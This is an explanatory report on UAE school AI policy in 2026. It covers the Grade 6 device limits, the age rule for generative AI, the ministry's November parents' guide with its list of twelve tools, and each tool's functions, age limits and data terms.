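A week before the Cabinet's decision, the ministry had announced that it would reduce the use of devices. Textbooks, notebooks and pens were to replace them in Arabic, English, mathematics and science. The limits cover 21,000 pupils in Grade 6, according to إبراهيم (2026), *«التربية» توسّع تنظيم استخدام الأدوات الرقمية إلى 21 ألف طالب*. That is about the expected size of a single grade in the government schools, so the limits probably apply to the whole grade.

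Before the decision, the ministry ran a trial in nine government schools and reported better results in the non-digital classrooms. Those preliminary findings are weak evidence for a change affecting 21,000 children, but returning to paper for one year is cheap and easy to reverse.

Government schools told parents that from 14 September Grade 6 pupils must leave their laptops at home for the whole year, Al Bayan reported. Pupils may still use them at home, within limits, when a subject or learning platform requires it. According to Emarat Al Youm, the schools were applying a ministry guide to reducing digital tools in learning. The announced policy covered four subjects, but leaving laptops at home also removes them from computing lessons, where AI is taught. Those lessons now depend on the school's own computers or on activities that don't need computers.

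### More AI and less screen time

Sarah Al Amiri, the Minister of Education, has defended both policies. According to a comment piece in The National (2026), her main reason for teaching about AI is that children will use the tools at home even if schools restrict them. In class, a teacher can help them question an answer and recognise an error. She also wants lessons to be more relevant. In May 2025 she told the news site Semafor that pupils had plenty of interests and ambitions but were "disengaged" in the classroom.

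According to *UAE schools to limit device use in core subjects* (Al Qaydi, 2026), she said at the August briefing that the policy cut screen time because officials had seen signs that screen use might affect reading, writing, language development, concentration and the connection between thinking and writing. She denied that the policy was a step away from technology, saying schools would keep using devices where they served a real educational purpose.

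For younger pupils the two aims are compatible. Grade 6 is just below the age rule's threshold, so the laptop ban doesn't take away any chatbot use that the ministry permits. Lessons about AI also don't need many screens. About a quarter of them deal with ethics, according to The National's piece, and *More AI and less screen time* (Abigael and Grassi, 2026) reported that teachers were using play and discussion to avoid relying more on devices. A class can learn how biased data misleads a program by sorting picture cards. If every dog on the example cards is brown, someone who has learned only from those cards may not count a white one as a dog. The teacher can make the cards with Gemini without adding to the pupils' screen time.

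The two policies conflict at home. If Al Amiri is right that children will use AI there anyway, an 11-year-old has a laptop at home all year, possibly with a chatbot on it, but her teachers are not allowed to guide her in using one. She can learn at school that chatbots make mistakes, but she cannot practise finding them there in a chatbot's answers to her own questions. Her parents have to supervise her chatbot use, and the schools have also asked them to regulate the laptop.

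A harder conflict, over writing, begins in Grade 7. In Grade 6 a pupil writes her Arabic composition by hand, partly because the minister wants to protect the connection between thinking and writing. A year later, once she is 13, she may ask ChatGPT for a draft if her teacher agrees. The trial did not test whether children should learn a skill before using a tool for it, as they learn arithmetic before they use calculators, though the ministry could reasonably defend its rules that way. The trial compared digital with non-digital classrooms, and the published results do not separate chatbots from other software or follow pupils from paper to AI. The ministry also reported gains across the different stages of schooling. If those gains are confirmed, they would support extending paper lessons into the grades where it now allows chatbots.

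## November 2026: the parents' guide and its list of twelve tools

The ministry and the AI Office launched a guide to AI for parents nine months after the classroom rules became public. The state news agency's launch report, carried by Emirates 24|7 as *Ministry of Education, AI Office launch ‘Parent’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence’* (2026), describes the guide as an accessible reference on the basic ideas of AI and its everyday uses. The Arabic version of the report names none of the twelve tools. Newspapers published the list two days after the launch and are again the main source for its wording.

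### What the guide covers

The launch text in Al Bayan presents the guide as a continuation of the effort to bring AI into government schools. Sarah Al Amiri, the Minister of Education, said parents needed practical guidance for their children to benefit from the technology safely. Omar Al Olama, the Minister of State for AI, whose office co-published the guide, called the family the first school. The launch text does not limit the guide to families with children in government schools.

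The guide explains machine learning, generative AI, algorithms and data. It then covers AI's effects on four areas of child development: cognitive, social and emotional, physical (health and growth), and digital and ethical. The launch text mentions benefits for learning, creativity and problem-solving, and advises balanced use. A later report in Al Bayan is more specific about cognitive effects. It says the ministry warns that excessive use may weaken children's attention, memory and creativity, but it cites no studies for this warning.

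For life at home, the ministry sets out seven foundations, which البيان's *7 مرتكزات لتعزيز ثقافة الذكاء الاصطناعي داخل الأسرة* (2026) lists:

1. talking with children about AI and taking part in what they do with it
2. teaching responsible use
3. setting a good example
4. learning together
5. using examples from daily life
6. setting healthy limits
7. treating AI as a companion that supports learning, within an ethical and balanced framework

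The ministry says parents do not need technical expertise for this. Its everyday examples include voice assistants, apps that recommend things, and traffic prediction, which parents can discuss without opening a chatbot. On the way to school, for example, a father can ask his daughter why the map app suggests leaving the main road when the traffic is still moving. She may work out that the app has learned from other mornings when the road filled up at eight, and that it could be wrong on a public holiday.

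The guide also answers parents' questions about the AI subject, which is compulsory from kindergarten to Grade 10. In Grades 11 and 12, only pupils who choose AI and technology study it. Teachers assess pupils through projects, practical activities and the subject's set assessments. If the February ban on generative AI in "official assessments" covers these projects, a Grade 9 pupil could be assessed on her use of smart tools without being allowed to use generative AI.

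### Eight risks and seven kinds of information

The ministry names eight risks of using AI without awareness or guidance. The Jordanian news site خبرني's *وزارة التربية الإماراتية تحذّر من 8 مخاطر لاستخدام الأطفال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) gives them in full, relying on the daily Emarat Al Youm, which had seen the guide:

- AI may produce inaccurate, incomplete or outdated information.
- Its answers may reflect bias and discrimination in the training data.
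- Children may accept answers as facts without questioning or checking them.
- People may make poor decisions if they rely entirely on AI, without consulting trustworthy sources or understanding the matter.
- Entering personal data may expose sensitive information.
- Children may reveal personal details or secrets while they interact with a system.
- The companies may store or process shared files and information, or third parties may get access to them.
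- Careless use may lead to unsafe or unsuitable results.

Most of these risks concern false answers or lost privacy. The list of risks does not include a child's emotional attachment to a chatbot, although the guide may cover this under social and emotional development.

Ata reports in *Does your child use AI?* that, to protect privacy, the ministry advises parents and pupils not to share seven kinds of information with AI tools: personal information, login details for school systems, identity card numbers, photographs, locations, private family information and sensitive school data. Locations and login details do not appear in the press accounts of the February rules.

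Pupils can easily give away some of this by accident. Suppose a Grade 9 pupil asks Copilot to check a geography essay about traffic in her neighbourhood. She has removed her name, but the essay mentions her street, the school at the end of it and the time her father leaves for work. She can change the street and school to "a residential street" and "a school", leave out when her father leaves, and still get useful comments on her argument.

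Parents should contact the school immediately about cyberbullying, hacking or misuse of data, and the school will direct them to the right reporting procedure. Contacting the school doesn't replace their duty under the child digital safety law to report harmful content to the authorities, so in a serious case they may have to do both.

### Homework

Al Bayan reports that the ministry advises pupils not to copy a chatbot's answers directly into their homework, and suggests using AI for brainstorming, revision and practice. The ministry also says parents should teach their children to acknowledge AI's help properly, check its information and understand the consequences of copying.

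The February rules, at least on the stricter reading, require a pupil to get the teacher's approval before handing in AI-generated text. The report does not mention this approval, so a parent who knows only the November advice might think that a line acknowledging AI help at the end of the essay is enough. For schoolwork, it is safer to follow both documents by asking the teacher first and then acknowledging the help.

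The ministry also wants families to try AI together in writing, art and homework, and to judge the results. It recommends setting a timetable for apps and devices, taking regular breaks, and keeping devices in shared rooms. A parent in the same room can see whether a child is asking for an explanation of fractions or for the answers to questions 1 to 10, which is harder to tell from the finished homework.

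### The tools and their suggested tasks

The list is much broader than the February annex, which contained only general chatbots. *الإمارات تدرج 12 أداة ذكاء اصطناعي للتعليم* (2026), from the Arabic news site الموقف العربي, describes all twelve as generative AI tools. It also says the guide contains sample prompts (written requests to an AI tool) for teachers and pupils.

Ata reports twelve suggested tasks, and each suits the tool in the same position on the list, so the guide probably gives one example for each tool. The table pairs them on that assumption. Ata confirms the connection only for the last three tools, as a group.

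| Tool | Purpose | Suggested task |
|---|---|---|
| Canva | Designing presentations and generating images | A science-fair poster on renewable energy |
| ImagineArt | Creating images and videos | A picture of the solar system with labelled planets |
| Suno | Producing audio and music | A short song to help pupils memorise the groups of the periodic table |
| Lovable | Building AI applications | A simple game to test biology vocabulary |
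| Perplexity | Answering questions and assisting with research | An explanation of gravity with documented sources and real-life examples |
| NotebookLM | Assisting with research | A study guide to a dictated text, with themes and discussion questions |
| Manus | Interactive AI assistant | A weekly plan with learning objectives, made from an entire curriculum |
| Falcon | Language model developed in the UAE | An explanation of Arabic grammar rules for Grade 6 |
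| Claude | Chatbot and assistant | A summary of essential mathematical concepts for Grade 7 |
| Gemini | Chatbot and assistant | A simple story to introduce Grade 3 pupils to recycling |
| ChatGPT 5 | Chatbot and assistant | Ten mathematics practice questions with answers for Grade 8 |
| Copilot | Chatbot and assistant | A review of geography essays, to find language errors and improve explanations |

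The listed purposes are brief, and some are not very informative. "Interactive AI assistant", the purpose given for Manus, could describe half the list and does not indicate that Manus is an AI agent. "ChatGPT 5" combines a product name with a model number, so it is unclear whether the entry still applies after OpenAI changes the model.

The tasks are sensible, but several need more checking than their descriptions suggest. If a catchy song puts hydrogen among the noble gases, pupils will find the mistake hard to forget. A pupil will probably learn more chemistry by writing the words herself and using Suno only for the tune. Wrong answers to the Grade 8 practice questions could do more harm than no answers, because a pupil who practises alone may abandon a correct method to match a wrong answer. A teacher or parent should work through the ten questions before the pupil does.

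The February rules also restrict some of the tasks. If the "dictated text" is a transcript of a lesson, everyone in the classroom must have consented to the transcription. Reviewing geography essays is allowed for ordinary coursework but not for an official assessment. When asked to improve the explanations, Copilot might end up writing them. If it only points out that a paragraph doesn't explain why the port grew, the pupil can add the reason herself, but if it writes the explanation, she needs her teacher's approval to keep the AI-generated text in her essay.

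### What it means to be on the list

The ministry's February wording was clearer, or at least the reporting of it was. Ata described the four tools in the annex as "approved" and "authorised" for learning and teaching. The November reports use weaker and more varied words:

| Report | Words for the tools |
|---|---|
| Al Bayan, 26 November | The guide "offers" a set of tools and applications, without naming them |
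| Ata, 28 November | "Lists", "identifies" and "recommended" in three versions of the headline, "identified" in the text |
| الموقف العربي, 28 November | "Included" in a guide |
| Ata, 29 November | "Identified" and "suggested" |

None of these reports calls the twelve tools "approved". A single verb is also weak evidence of the tools' status, because the three versions of the headline on Ata's article range from a neutral description to an endorsement.

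The difference matters because the two guides set different conditions. The February rules forbid unapproved generative AI platforms in class. For schoolwork in general, the ministry now tells parents to direct their children to tools that the school or the ministry "approves or recommends", according to Al Bayan. A tool that is recommended but not approved would meet the November condition but not the February one.

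It is unclear whether the list permits government schools to use all twelve tools in class. Some of the tasks clearly belong to teachers, such as turning a curriculum into a weekly plan. Ata and الموقف العربي also both connect the list with the safe and responsible use of generative AI in classrooms, a phrase almost identical to the title of the classroom guide. The ministry had promised to update that guide regularly, so the twelve tools could come from a new version of its annex, which would mean they are approved. But Ata and الموقف العربي may have taken the phrase from a heading in the parents' guide.

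There are stronger reasons to doubt that the eight new tools are approved for government classrooms. Teachers in government schools have needed the ministry's approval for digital learning tools since September, and the November reports do not mention any evaluation of Suno, Lovable or the others. The launch announcement does not mention an approval either, and a guide for parents is an unlikely place to tell teachers about one. According to Education Middle East, the ministry said in February that any use outside approved frameworks would have consequences, so a teacher who relied on the list would be taking a risk.

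The list makes more sense as advice for the home. The ministry asks parents to explore AI tools with their children and to choose approved or recommended ones, so parents need some names. But it also warns them against using just any online application for schoolwork, because some public applications have age restrictions, privacy risks and unsuitable content. ChatGPT and Suno are public applications too. If the twelve are the ministry's recommendations, it must consider them better than other public tools, yet none of the reports explains how it chose them.

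The ministry may also have meant the tools only as examples of what AI can do. Listing one task for each tool would suit that purpose, and الموقف العربي thinks the aim was to show uses beyond conversation and text. It found no requirement for schools to use the tools and no link to particular curricula. But parents who have just read that they should use recommended tools will probably take the twelve products named in the same guide as recommendations.

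On this evidence, the list is best treated as advice to families, with the tools as examples. When teachers in government schools use generative AI in class, they should keep to the four tools unless the ministry confirms that the other eight are approved. Private schools in Dubai can continue to review tools themselves. Canva's place on the list gives them some support for choosing it, but they should still check its terms.

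This uncertainty could cause trouble for a pupil's project. Suppose a 14-year-old at a government school uses Lovable at home to make a game about the parts of a cell, and her biology teacher wants the class to play it. If the ministry recommends Lovable, her work at home follows the November advice. The class can play the game without opening Lovable, so the February ban on unapproved AI platforms may not apply. The September ban might apply, because it covers free digital resources as well as AI, although the ministry was probably not thinking of games made by pupils. The teacher could avoid the problem by having the class play the game on paper.

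### The examples and the age rule

Three of the suggested tasks are for pupils in Grades 3, 6 and 7, most or all of whom are too young to use generative AI under the February rules. These tasks comply with the age rule only if someone old enough types the prompt.

The Grade 3 story is the easiest case. Ata describes it as a story to introduce pupils to recycling, which sounds like a task for an adult. A teacher can ask Gemini for a story about a plastic bottle, check that it is accurate and read it aloud, so the children never use the chatbot themselves. They may suggest an ending if the teacher types it and leaves out their names.

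The grammar explanation is more ambiguous. According to الموقف العربي, the prompt is for explaining a grammar rule to a single pupil. An 11-year-old stuck on her homework could easily type such a request herself, but the February rules don't allow her to. Her teacher could ask Falcon to explain the verb *kana* ("was"), which puts the predicate in the accusative, so that *barid* ("cold") becomes *baridan* in "the weather was cold". The teacher would have to check every ending before printing the page, because a pupil who is still learning the rule may not notice a wrong one.

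Neither Ata nor الموقف العربي reports that the guide specifies who should type these prompts. The samples are for teachers and pupils, and the guide is for parents, so it could be any of the three. If the ministry expects pupils in Grades 3 and 6 to type them, it has contradicted its own age rule. It is more plausible that adults are meant to type the prompts for the younger grades, which would not conflict with the rule. But parents may not know the February rules, and the examples would be clearer if they said "for a teacher or parent to use".

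The parents' guide is also milder about age than the February ban. According to Al Bayan, it recommends generative AI tools for pupils aged 13 and over. This probably means only that children should wait until they are 13, not that the ministry wants 13-year-olds to use generative AI, because Al Bayan reports the advice alongside a reminder to consider children's age and maturity when choosing tools.

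The change from a ban to a recommendation does not necessarily mean the ministry has relaxed its rule. It can discipline pupils for what they do in class but has no similar authority over parents at home, so it is natural for a parents' guide to give advice. Reports of the November guide do not mention the ministry withdrawing the February rules, so schools should continue to treat 13 as the minimum age.

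A 12-year-old in Grade 7 is too young under both documents. Suppose a boy turns 13 in March and his class studies ratios in January. His teacher may have Claude summarise the topic, then check the summary and give everyone a copy. A classmate who turned 13 in October may ask Claude for another example, with the teacher's permission and supervision, but the boy may not. He can ask the teacher to put the question to Claude for him.

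That evening at home, his mother could also ask it for him and discuss the answer. If he types the question himself, he goes against the ministry's recommendation and, if the question is for homework, probably against the school's rules. To have his own account, he would generally also need a parent's consent under the child digital safety law.

A 13-year-old repeating Grade 6 meets the age recommendation in the November guide, which the reports give without a grade limit, but the February rules still bar him because of his grade. His parents could let him use a chatbot at home for a hobby without going against either document, but his teacher could not let him use it in class.

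For "other tools", the parents' guide advises families to follow the developers' age guidance and to supervise children where necessary. "Other tools" presumably means non-generative AI tools, such as an app that chooses the next arithmetic exercise based on a child's earlier answers. The wording could make a parent think that a developer's lower age limit overrides the ministry's recommendation, but that would make little sense for the twelve tools, which are all generative. If a developer sets a minimum age higher than 13, the family should follow the higher one.

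"Where necessary" is also weaker than the February standard, which requires direct human supervision of AI use in schools, according to Communicate Online. At home, the ministry leaves parents to judge how closely to watch a 13-year-old, which is realistic, since few could sit through every conversation.

### Reactions

The first reports contain little independent reaction. Ata's articles of 28 and 29 November and Al Bayan's reports on the guide quote or summarise the ministry and its officials, but no teachers, parents or outside experts. الموقف العربي comes closest to criticism, noting that the ministry has given no details of how it will monitor the use of the tools or evaluate their effect on learning.

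In August, before the launch, Gajitos's *UAE families draw the line* described parents who accepted AI as a learning aid but set rules so that their children would think first and not have it do their homework. The ministry's homework advice is very close to these rules, so these parents will probably find little in it that they object to or don't already do.

Experts were more worried in October, when they warned in Al Bayan about pupils' growing use of AI to complete schoolwork and about threats to privacy. A pupil could upload a picture of a textbook page and finish an assignment in minutes. The November advice against copying answers covers that case, but the advice against sharing photographs probably doesn't, because it seems to be about pictures of people.

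Emarat Al Youm reported that government schools were already holding meetings and workshops in September to prepare parents for AI at home, covering its concepts, tools, opportunities and risks. Ata's article of 29 November calls the twelve tools "suggested" and repeats the advice to use approved or recommended applications, but does not make clear whether a suggested tool counts as either. Parents may therefore be unsure whether their children can use tools such as Suno or Lovable for a school project.

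## The twelve tools: what each does, and its terms for children

The company that runs each tool decides who may sign up, so a pupil may be refused an account even if the tool is on the ministry's list. Manus accepts only adults. Anthropic's consumer terms for Claude also excluded under-18s in 2025, which is more awkward for the ministry because Claude is one of the four tools it approved for classrooms in February.

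The tools also do different things with a request, so adults have to watch for different mistakes.

### ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude

ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, Gemini to Google, Copilot to Microsoft and Claude to Anthropic, all American companies. The four chatbots handle a typed question in much the same way. The program combines the question with the earlier conversation and instructions written by the company. The language model then produces an answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. If the question needs recent facts or a calculation, the program may first search the web or run code and give the model the results.

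A chatbot bases its answer partly on the wording of the question, so a mistake in the question can carry over into the answer. A pupil who asks why the Dead Sea is the deepest lake in the world may get an explanation of rift valleys, even though the deepest lake is Baikal. Current chatbots usually correct an error like this, but a child who has made the mistake will find it hard to notice when they don't.

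Supervision is harder than it was in February, because the products keep changing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe several additions from September and October that affect pupils:

- Users can lock a conversation, which hides it from the normal history behind a PIN or the device's own security. A parent who scrolls through a child's history will not see it.
- The phone apps can hold two accounts at once. A pupil can switch from an account the school manages to a personal one without signing out.
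- Paid accounts can turn an audio file into a transcript. With a recording of a lesson, this would need the consent of everyone in the room under the February rules.
- All accounts can make flashcards from uploaded notes, which is a good use for revision as long as somebody checks the cards.

Gemini's Guided Learning setting leads the user towards an answer instead of giving it, according to Google's *AI and learning*. Pupils have to choose this setting, and those who most want to finish their homework quickly probably won't.

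Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, rated Gemini's app for schools "High Risk" in January. *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* explains that this was partly because the app treated a sixth grader and a pupil in the last year of high school the same. The criticism also applies in the UAE, where the age rule admits pupils from 13-year-olds in Grade 7 to 18-year-olds in Grade 12.

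### What "ChatGPT 5" means

The "5" in the ministry's "ChatGPT 5" refers to GPT-5, a model that ChatGPT used to run on. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, then released GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

By the end of October 2026, a month before the parents' guide came out, ordinary conversations in ChatGPT ran on GPT-6. People on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan got GPT-6 Luna, while those on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans got GPT-6 Sol. Two classmates who use ChatGPT may therefore get answers from different models if they are on different plans.

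The ministry almost certainly meant ChatGPT as a product. Read literally, the entry would allow a model that ChatGPT had already replaced. The age limit and data terms apply to the account, so the change of model does not affect who may sign up. But a new model can give different answers, so a teacher who tested practice questions last year should test them again before giving the same prompt to a class.

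### Falcon and Arabic

Falcon is a family of language models from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi. TII has released many versions since 2023. Some are small enough to run on a laptop, while the largest early version had 180 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The ministry's list does not specify a version.

Pupils can reach Falcon most simply through TII's own chat website, which works like any other chatbot. TII also publishes the parameters of most versions for anyone to download, so a school or a software company can run Falcon on its own computers and build a chatbot around it. Pupils' questions then need not leave the school's systems, as they do with an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude account. But the school would also have to do work that OpenAI or Google normally does, such as filtering unsuitable answers and keeping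 the service secure, and few schools have the staff for that. A ready-made product from a company such as AI71 is more realistic. Abu Dhabi set up AI71, one of the ministry's partners for the AI subject, in 2023 to build commercial products on Falcon.

In May 2025, TII released Falcon Arabic, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on original Arabic writing, including dialects, rather than on translations. TII reported that the model matched others up to ten times its size on Arabic tests. In January 2026, TII released a successor, Falcon-H1 Arabic, in sizes of up to 34 billion parameters.

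These are the developer's own results, and general tests of Arabic are a poor measure of how well a model explains grammar to Grade 6, the task in the parents' guide. Everyday Arabic writing leaves out most short vowels, and many case endings are short vowels, so a model's training text contains the words far more often than their correct endings. For example, the particle *inna* puts the subject of a sentence in the accusative and leaves the predicate in the nominative, as in *inna al-jawwa baridun* ("indeed, the weather is cold"). The verb *kana* does the reverse. If a chatbot confused the two, the resulting sentence would look reasonable to an 11-year-old.

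A teacher can test Falcon's reliability by giving it twenty sentences from the textbook and asking for every grammatical ending. She should give the same sentences to Gemini and ChatGPT, because a model developed in the UAE may not be the best at Arabic grammar.

### Perplexity and NotebookLM

Perplexity, from an American company of the same name, is the tool on the list most like a search engine. It turns a question into web searches, selects passages from the pages it finds, and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer with numbered links.

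The links make the answer easier to check, but they can also make it look more reliable than it is, because a linked page may not support the sentence next to the link. If a pupil asks about gravity on Mars, the figure in the answer could link to a page about the Moon. To check the figure, she has to open the page and find it there. The search also covers pages written for adults, so an innocent question can lead a pupil to material that breaks the February content rules.

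Google's NotebookLM works from documents the user supplies. A pupil uploads her notes or a chapter and asks a question, and the program finds the relevant passages and writes an answer that cites them. It can also turn the material into quizzes, flashcards, or an audio or video summary.

This reduces the risk of invented facts, but errors in the notes can carry over into the output. If a pupil has written down that plants take in oxygen to make sugar, she may get a quiz that marks the wrong answer as correct. The teacher's own handout is better material, provided the school has the right to upload it. Uploading a photograph of a classmate's notebook with his name on the cover would break the ministry's data rules.

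Google renamed NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook on 16 July 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*). By then, more than 30 million people used it. The parents' guide came out four months later but still used the old name, and its ChatGPT entry also used an outdated name. This suggests that the ministry drew up the list some time before publishing it or worked from older material.

NotebookLM remains a separate product, but it overlaps with Gemini. Google announced in *Take your notebooks further by adding NotebookLM as a source* (2026) that, from January 2026, pupils of any age with a school account could add a notebook to a conversation in the Gemini app. This makes the February rules unclear, because the ministry approved Gemini for classrooms but not NotebookLM. A pupil who opens her notebook in Gemini is using an approved chatbot to read material she prepared in an unapproved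 tool. The ministry probably did not consider this case, so a school that wants to allow it should ask.

### Canva, ImagineArt and Suno

Canva, made by the Australian company of the same name, is mainly a design program with templates for posters and slides. Its AI features generate pictures, text or whole layouts from a description. ImagineArt, which grew out of Vyro, a start-up founded in Pakistan, focuses on pictures and video.

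An image generator typically starts with random dots and removes the randomness in many small steps, guided by the description, until a picture appears. It does not use a chart of the solar system, so a polished picture can show the planets in the wrong order, with the labels for Uranus and Neptune swapped. In Canva, a pupil can delete a wrong label and type a new one if the label is separate text. If it is part of the image, she usually has to generate the picture again, and the new version may contain a different mistake. For the ministry's science examples, it is safer to generate the picture without words and add the labels by hand.

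Suno, made by an American company of the same name, generates songs from lyrics or a subject. If the user gives only a subject, a language model writes the lyrics. Suno's own model then generates the vocals and instruments together as a recording. A pupil who finds a factual error in a verse has to correct the words and generate at least that part again. Record companies sued Suno in 2024 over its use of copyrighted recordings in training. The classroom guide forbids people to circulate copyrighted material. That rule probably does not apply to Suno's training, but it would apply to a pupil who uploaded a well-known song for Suno to rework.

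The worst thing a child can do with these tools is make a humiliating fake of a classmate, which an image or video generator may produce from a photograph in seconds. The February rules ban both deepfakes and uploading other people's photographs. Companies block some of these requests, but a teacher shouldn't rely on that. She can rule out pictures of real people in assignments that don't need them, such as ones about planets or recycling.

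Canva is the only one of the three with a well-known version for schools, Canva for Education. Teachers invite pupils, and administrators decide whether pupils get the AI features. This may explain why Dubai British School uses it.

### Lovable and Manus

Lovable, from a Swedish company, turns a description into working software. It writes the code, runs it and shows a preview, and the user asks for changes until the result is right. They can then publish the software at a web address without reading any of the code.

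This is attractive for a 14-year-old who wants to make a vocabulary game, but publishing a game brings privacy risks that a poster does not. A scoreboard has to store its scores somewhere, so if her classmates enter their full names, she has put their personal data into an outside service and perhaps made it visible to strangers. In 2025 security researchers found websites made with Lovable that exposed people's information because nobody had set proper rules for who could read the database. A game that stores no names or scores avoids these risks and tests the vocabulary just as well.

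Manus is an AI agent that can open files, browse the web and write documents on a virtual computer in the company's data centre, without a person guiding each step. In the March 2025 demonstration that made it known, it opened a compressed folder of job applications, scored them against the user's criteria and ranked the best candidates, according to The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (2026).

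A teacher might want to use it on thirty essays, but that would break the ministry's data rules if the essays had pupils' names on them. The ministry's own example of turning a curriculum into a weekly plan is better, because a curriculum contains no personal data and a teacher can check the plan against the original. She should look especially for missing topics, such as a unit on fractions, because a plan can look complete without them.

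Manus has changed owners twice in a year. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, is registered in Singapore but has Chinese origins. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought it in December 2025. Chinese regulators ordered Meta in April 2026 to undo the purchase, and a group of former investors then bought the company back for $2 billion. *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (Caixin Global, 2026) cites a person close to Manus as saying that the Chinese internet company Tencent is now the largest shareholder. By October Manus had begun a US$500 million "reset", according to *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026).

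Ownership matters to a school because the company's owner controls the data. A school that checked Manus in November 2025 and approved it for staff would have been dealing with Meta by January and Tencent's group by September, without choosing either.

Customers also lost work in the separation. Manus announced that it would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December 2025 and notify them in the app and by email, according to a Reuters report, *AI startup Manus to go independent again as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). The Next Web dated the deletion to 24 August, after 12 days' notice. Users who had downloaded their data could restore it from the following day. A teacher who kept her lesson plans only in Manus could have lost two terms' worth over the summer holidays.

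### Age limits and data terms

The table gives the main terms for six of the tools and the date of each entry. "Training" means the company may use what pupils type or upload to improve its models.

| Tool | Consumer account | School account | Training | Offered in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | From 13, with a parent's permission until 18 (January 2026) | Minors need a parent's consent (undated business terms) | Consumer: yes, unless the user opts out (January 2026). School: not by default (2025) | Yes (2025) |
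| Gemini | From 13 in most countries, younger only through an account a parent manages (2025) | Any age, if the school allows it (August 2026) | Consumer: possible when the account saves activity (2025). School: no (2025) | Yes (2025) |
| NotebookLM | From 13 (2025) | Any age (January 2026) | Consumer: no, except for feedback (2025). School: no (2025) | Yes (2025) |
| Copilot | From 13 in most countries (2025) | From 13 (2025) | Not from school accounts or signed-in under-18s (2025) | Yes (2025) |
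| Claude | From 18 (2025) | For universities, not schools (2025) | Consumer: yes, unless the user turns it off (2025) | Yes (2025) |
| Manus | From 18 (February 2025) | Not established | Yes, in aggregated and anonymised form (February 2025) | Not established |

Companies change their terms often, so a school should treat the entries for 2025 as a starting point and read the current terms before it opens accounts. The table leaves out Perplexity, Canva, ImagineArt, Suno and Lovable, so a school should treat those tools as unchecked. Falcon's terms depend on who runs the chatbot.

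In government classrooms, the companies' terms matter most for the four approved chatbots, because the February rules bar the other eight unless the ministry approves them. Copilot's terms match the ministry's age rule exactly. ChatGPT's terms fit the rule too, but also require a parent's permission. Gemini's school accounts have no minimum age, so the school has to apply the ministry's. Claude's 2025 terms do not fit the rule. Private schools that choose their own tools, and parents at home, have to check the terms of all twelve.

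OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) go further than the ministry's rules on permission, requiring a parent or guardian to agree to the account until the user is 18. The child digital safety law's special consent requirement for data ends at 13. A 16-year-old in Grade 11 who signs up without a parent or guardian's permission breaks OpenAI's terms, even if her teacher has approved every use of ChatGPT.

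OpenAI's terms also forbid users from passing off ChatGPT's output as human work, so an undisclosed AI essay breaches those terms as well as the ministry's honesty rules. Users also may not use output about a person to make important decisions about them, explicitly including educational ones. A teacher may ask ChatGPT for ten questions on percentages, but should not use it to decide which pupils move to the lower mathematics group.

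Data location may matter to some schools. OpenAI can run some of its models on computers in the UAE, but according to its October release notes, GPT-6.1 Terra does not support this. The restriction does not depend on where the user is. It changes little for pupils, because the ministry forbids them to enter personal data regardless of where the model runs.

### School accounts and consumer accounts

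The same chatbot can have quite different protections on a consumer account and a school account. The child or parent is the customer on a consumer account and has to find the setting that controls whether their data is used for training. When the school is the customer, its administrator makes most of the choices.

Administrators of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for educational institutions, can add, remove and suspend users. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated on 13 November, they may also be able to read, share and delete what users have written, and see records of how they use the service. This lets schools supervise pupils, but it also means that staff may be able to read what a pupil tells the chatbot about trouble at home. Schools should explain this to pupils before they start using it.

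The age rules and the need for consent still apply to school accounts. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid an organisation to send the company personal information about children under 13, or to let minors use the services without a parent's consent. Before a Grade 8 class uses ChatGPT on accounts under those terms, the school has to get a parent's consent for every pupil. A primary teacher who pastes in her class list breaks these terms as well as the ministry's ban, even if no child uses the chatbot.

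The consumer terms forbid users to give their password to others or make their account available to anyone else, so a class of 24 pupils may not take turns on one account, and a ten-year-old may not borrow a parent's login in the evening. A teacher who keeps control of her own account, types the question herself and shows the answer on the board is in a much better position, because she is the one using it.

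If a pupil opens a personal ChatGPT account with her school email address, OpenAI may move it into the school's business account, where an administrator can see its contents. She should get notice first. Schools with a business account may welcome the move, but a pupil who thought her conversations were private will not.

OpenAI publishes separate *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) for ChatGPT for Teachers. It launched the product for American schoolteachers in late 2025, so teachers in the UAE would need to check whether they are eligible.

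Google does not use the Search history of school accounts to train generative AI, according to its *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*. It may still use a pupil's earlier searches to adapt her results if the school has personalised recommendations switched on. If she has looked up volcanoes all week, for example, Search may relate a later science explanation to volcanoes.

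### Tools that exclude under-18s

Manus says on its help pages that the platform is not intended for anyone under 18, and that the company will take steps to delete a child's data if it finds it collected the data without a parent's consent. Manus' *Platform Service Terms* (2025), which predate Meta's purchase, set the same age limit. The company has changed hands twice since those terms took effect, so a school should check that the limit still applies.

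A teacher can use Manus for her own preparation if her school allows it and, in a government school, the ministry has approved the tool. She may not be allowed to use it for a pupil, because the 2025 terms require anyone who uses Manus on behalf of a minor to be the child's parent or guardian. The distinction is not sharp, but planning a term's lessons for a class looks like the teacher's own work, while running a 15-year-old's research project through Manus at his request looks like use on his behalf.

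His father could do it for him under the same clause, and would then be accepting the terms for both of them, including a permanent licence for Manus to use their anonymised data to improve the service. It would also be poor training for the boy, because the agent would find the sources, read them and write the report for him. If the work is for school, the February rule against leaving a task entirely to AI applies whoever types the request.

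Claude is the harder case, because the ministry approved it for pupils' supervised use and at least one Dubai school has repeated the approval in its own policy. The ministry can decide what government schools permit, but not who may have an account with Anthropic. If the 2025 age limit still applies, a 13-year-old who asks Claude for help with ratios under her teacher's supervision breaks Anthropic's terms, even though her teacher and the ministry's rules allow it.

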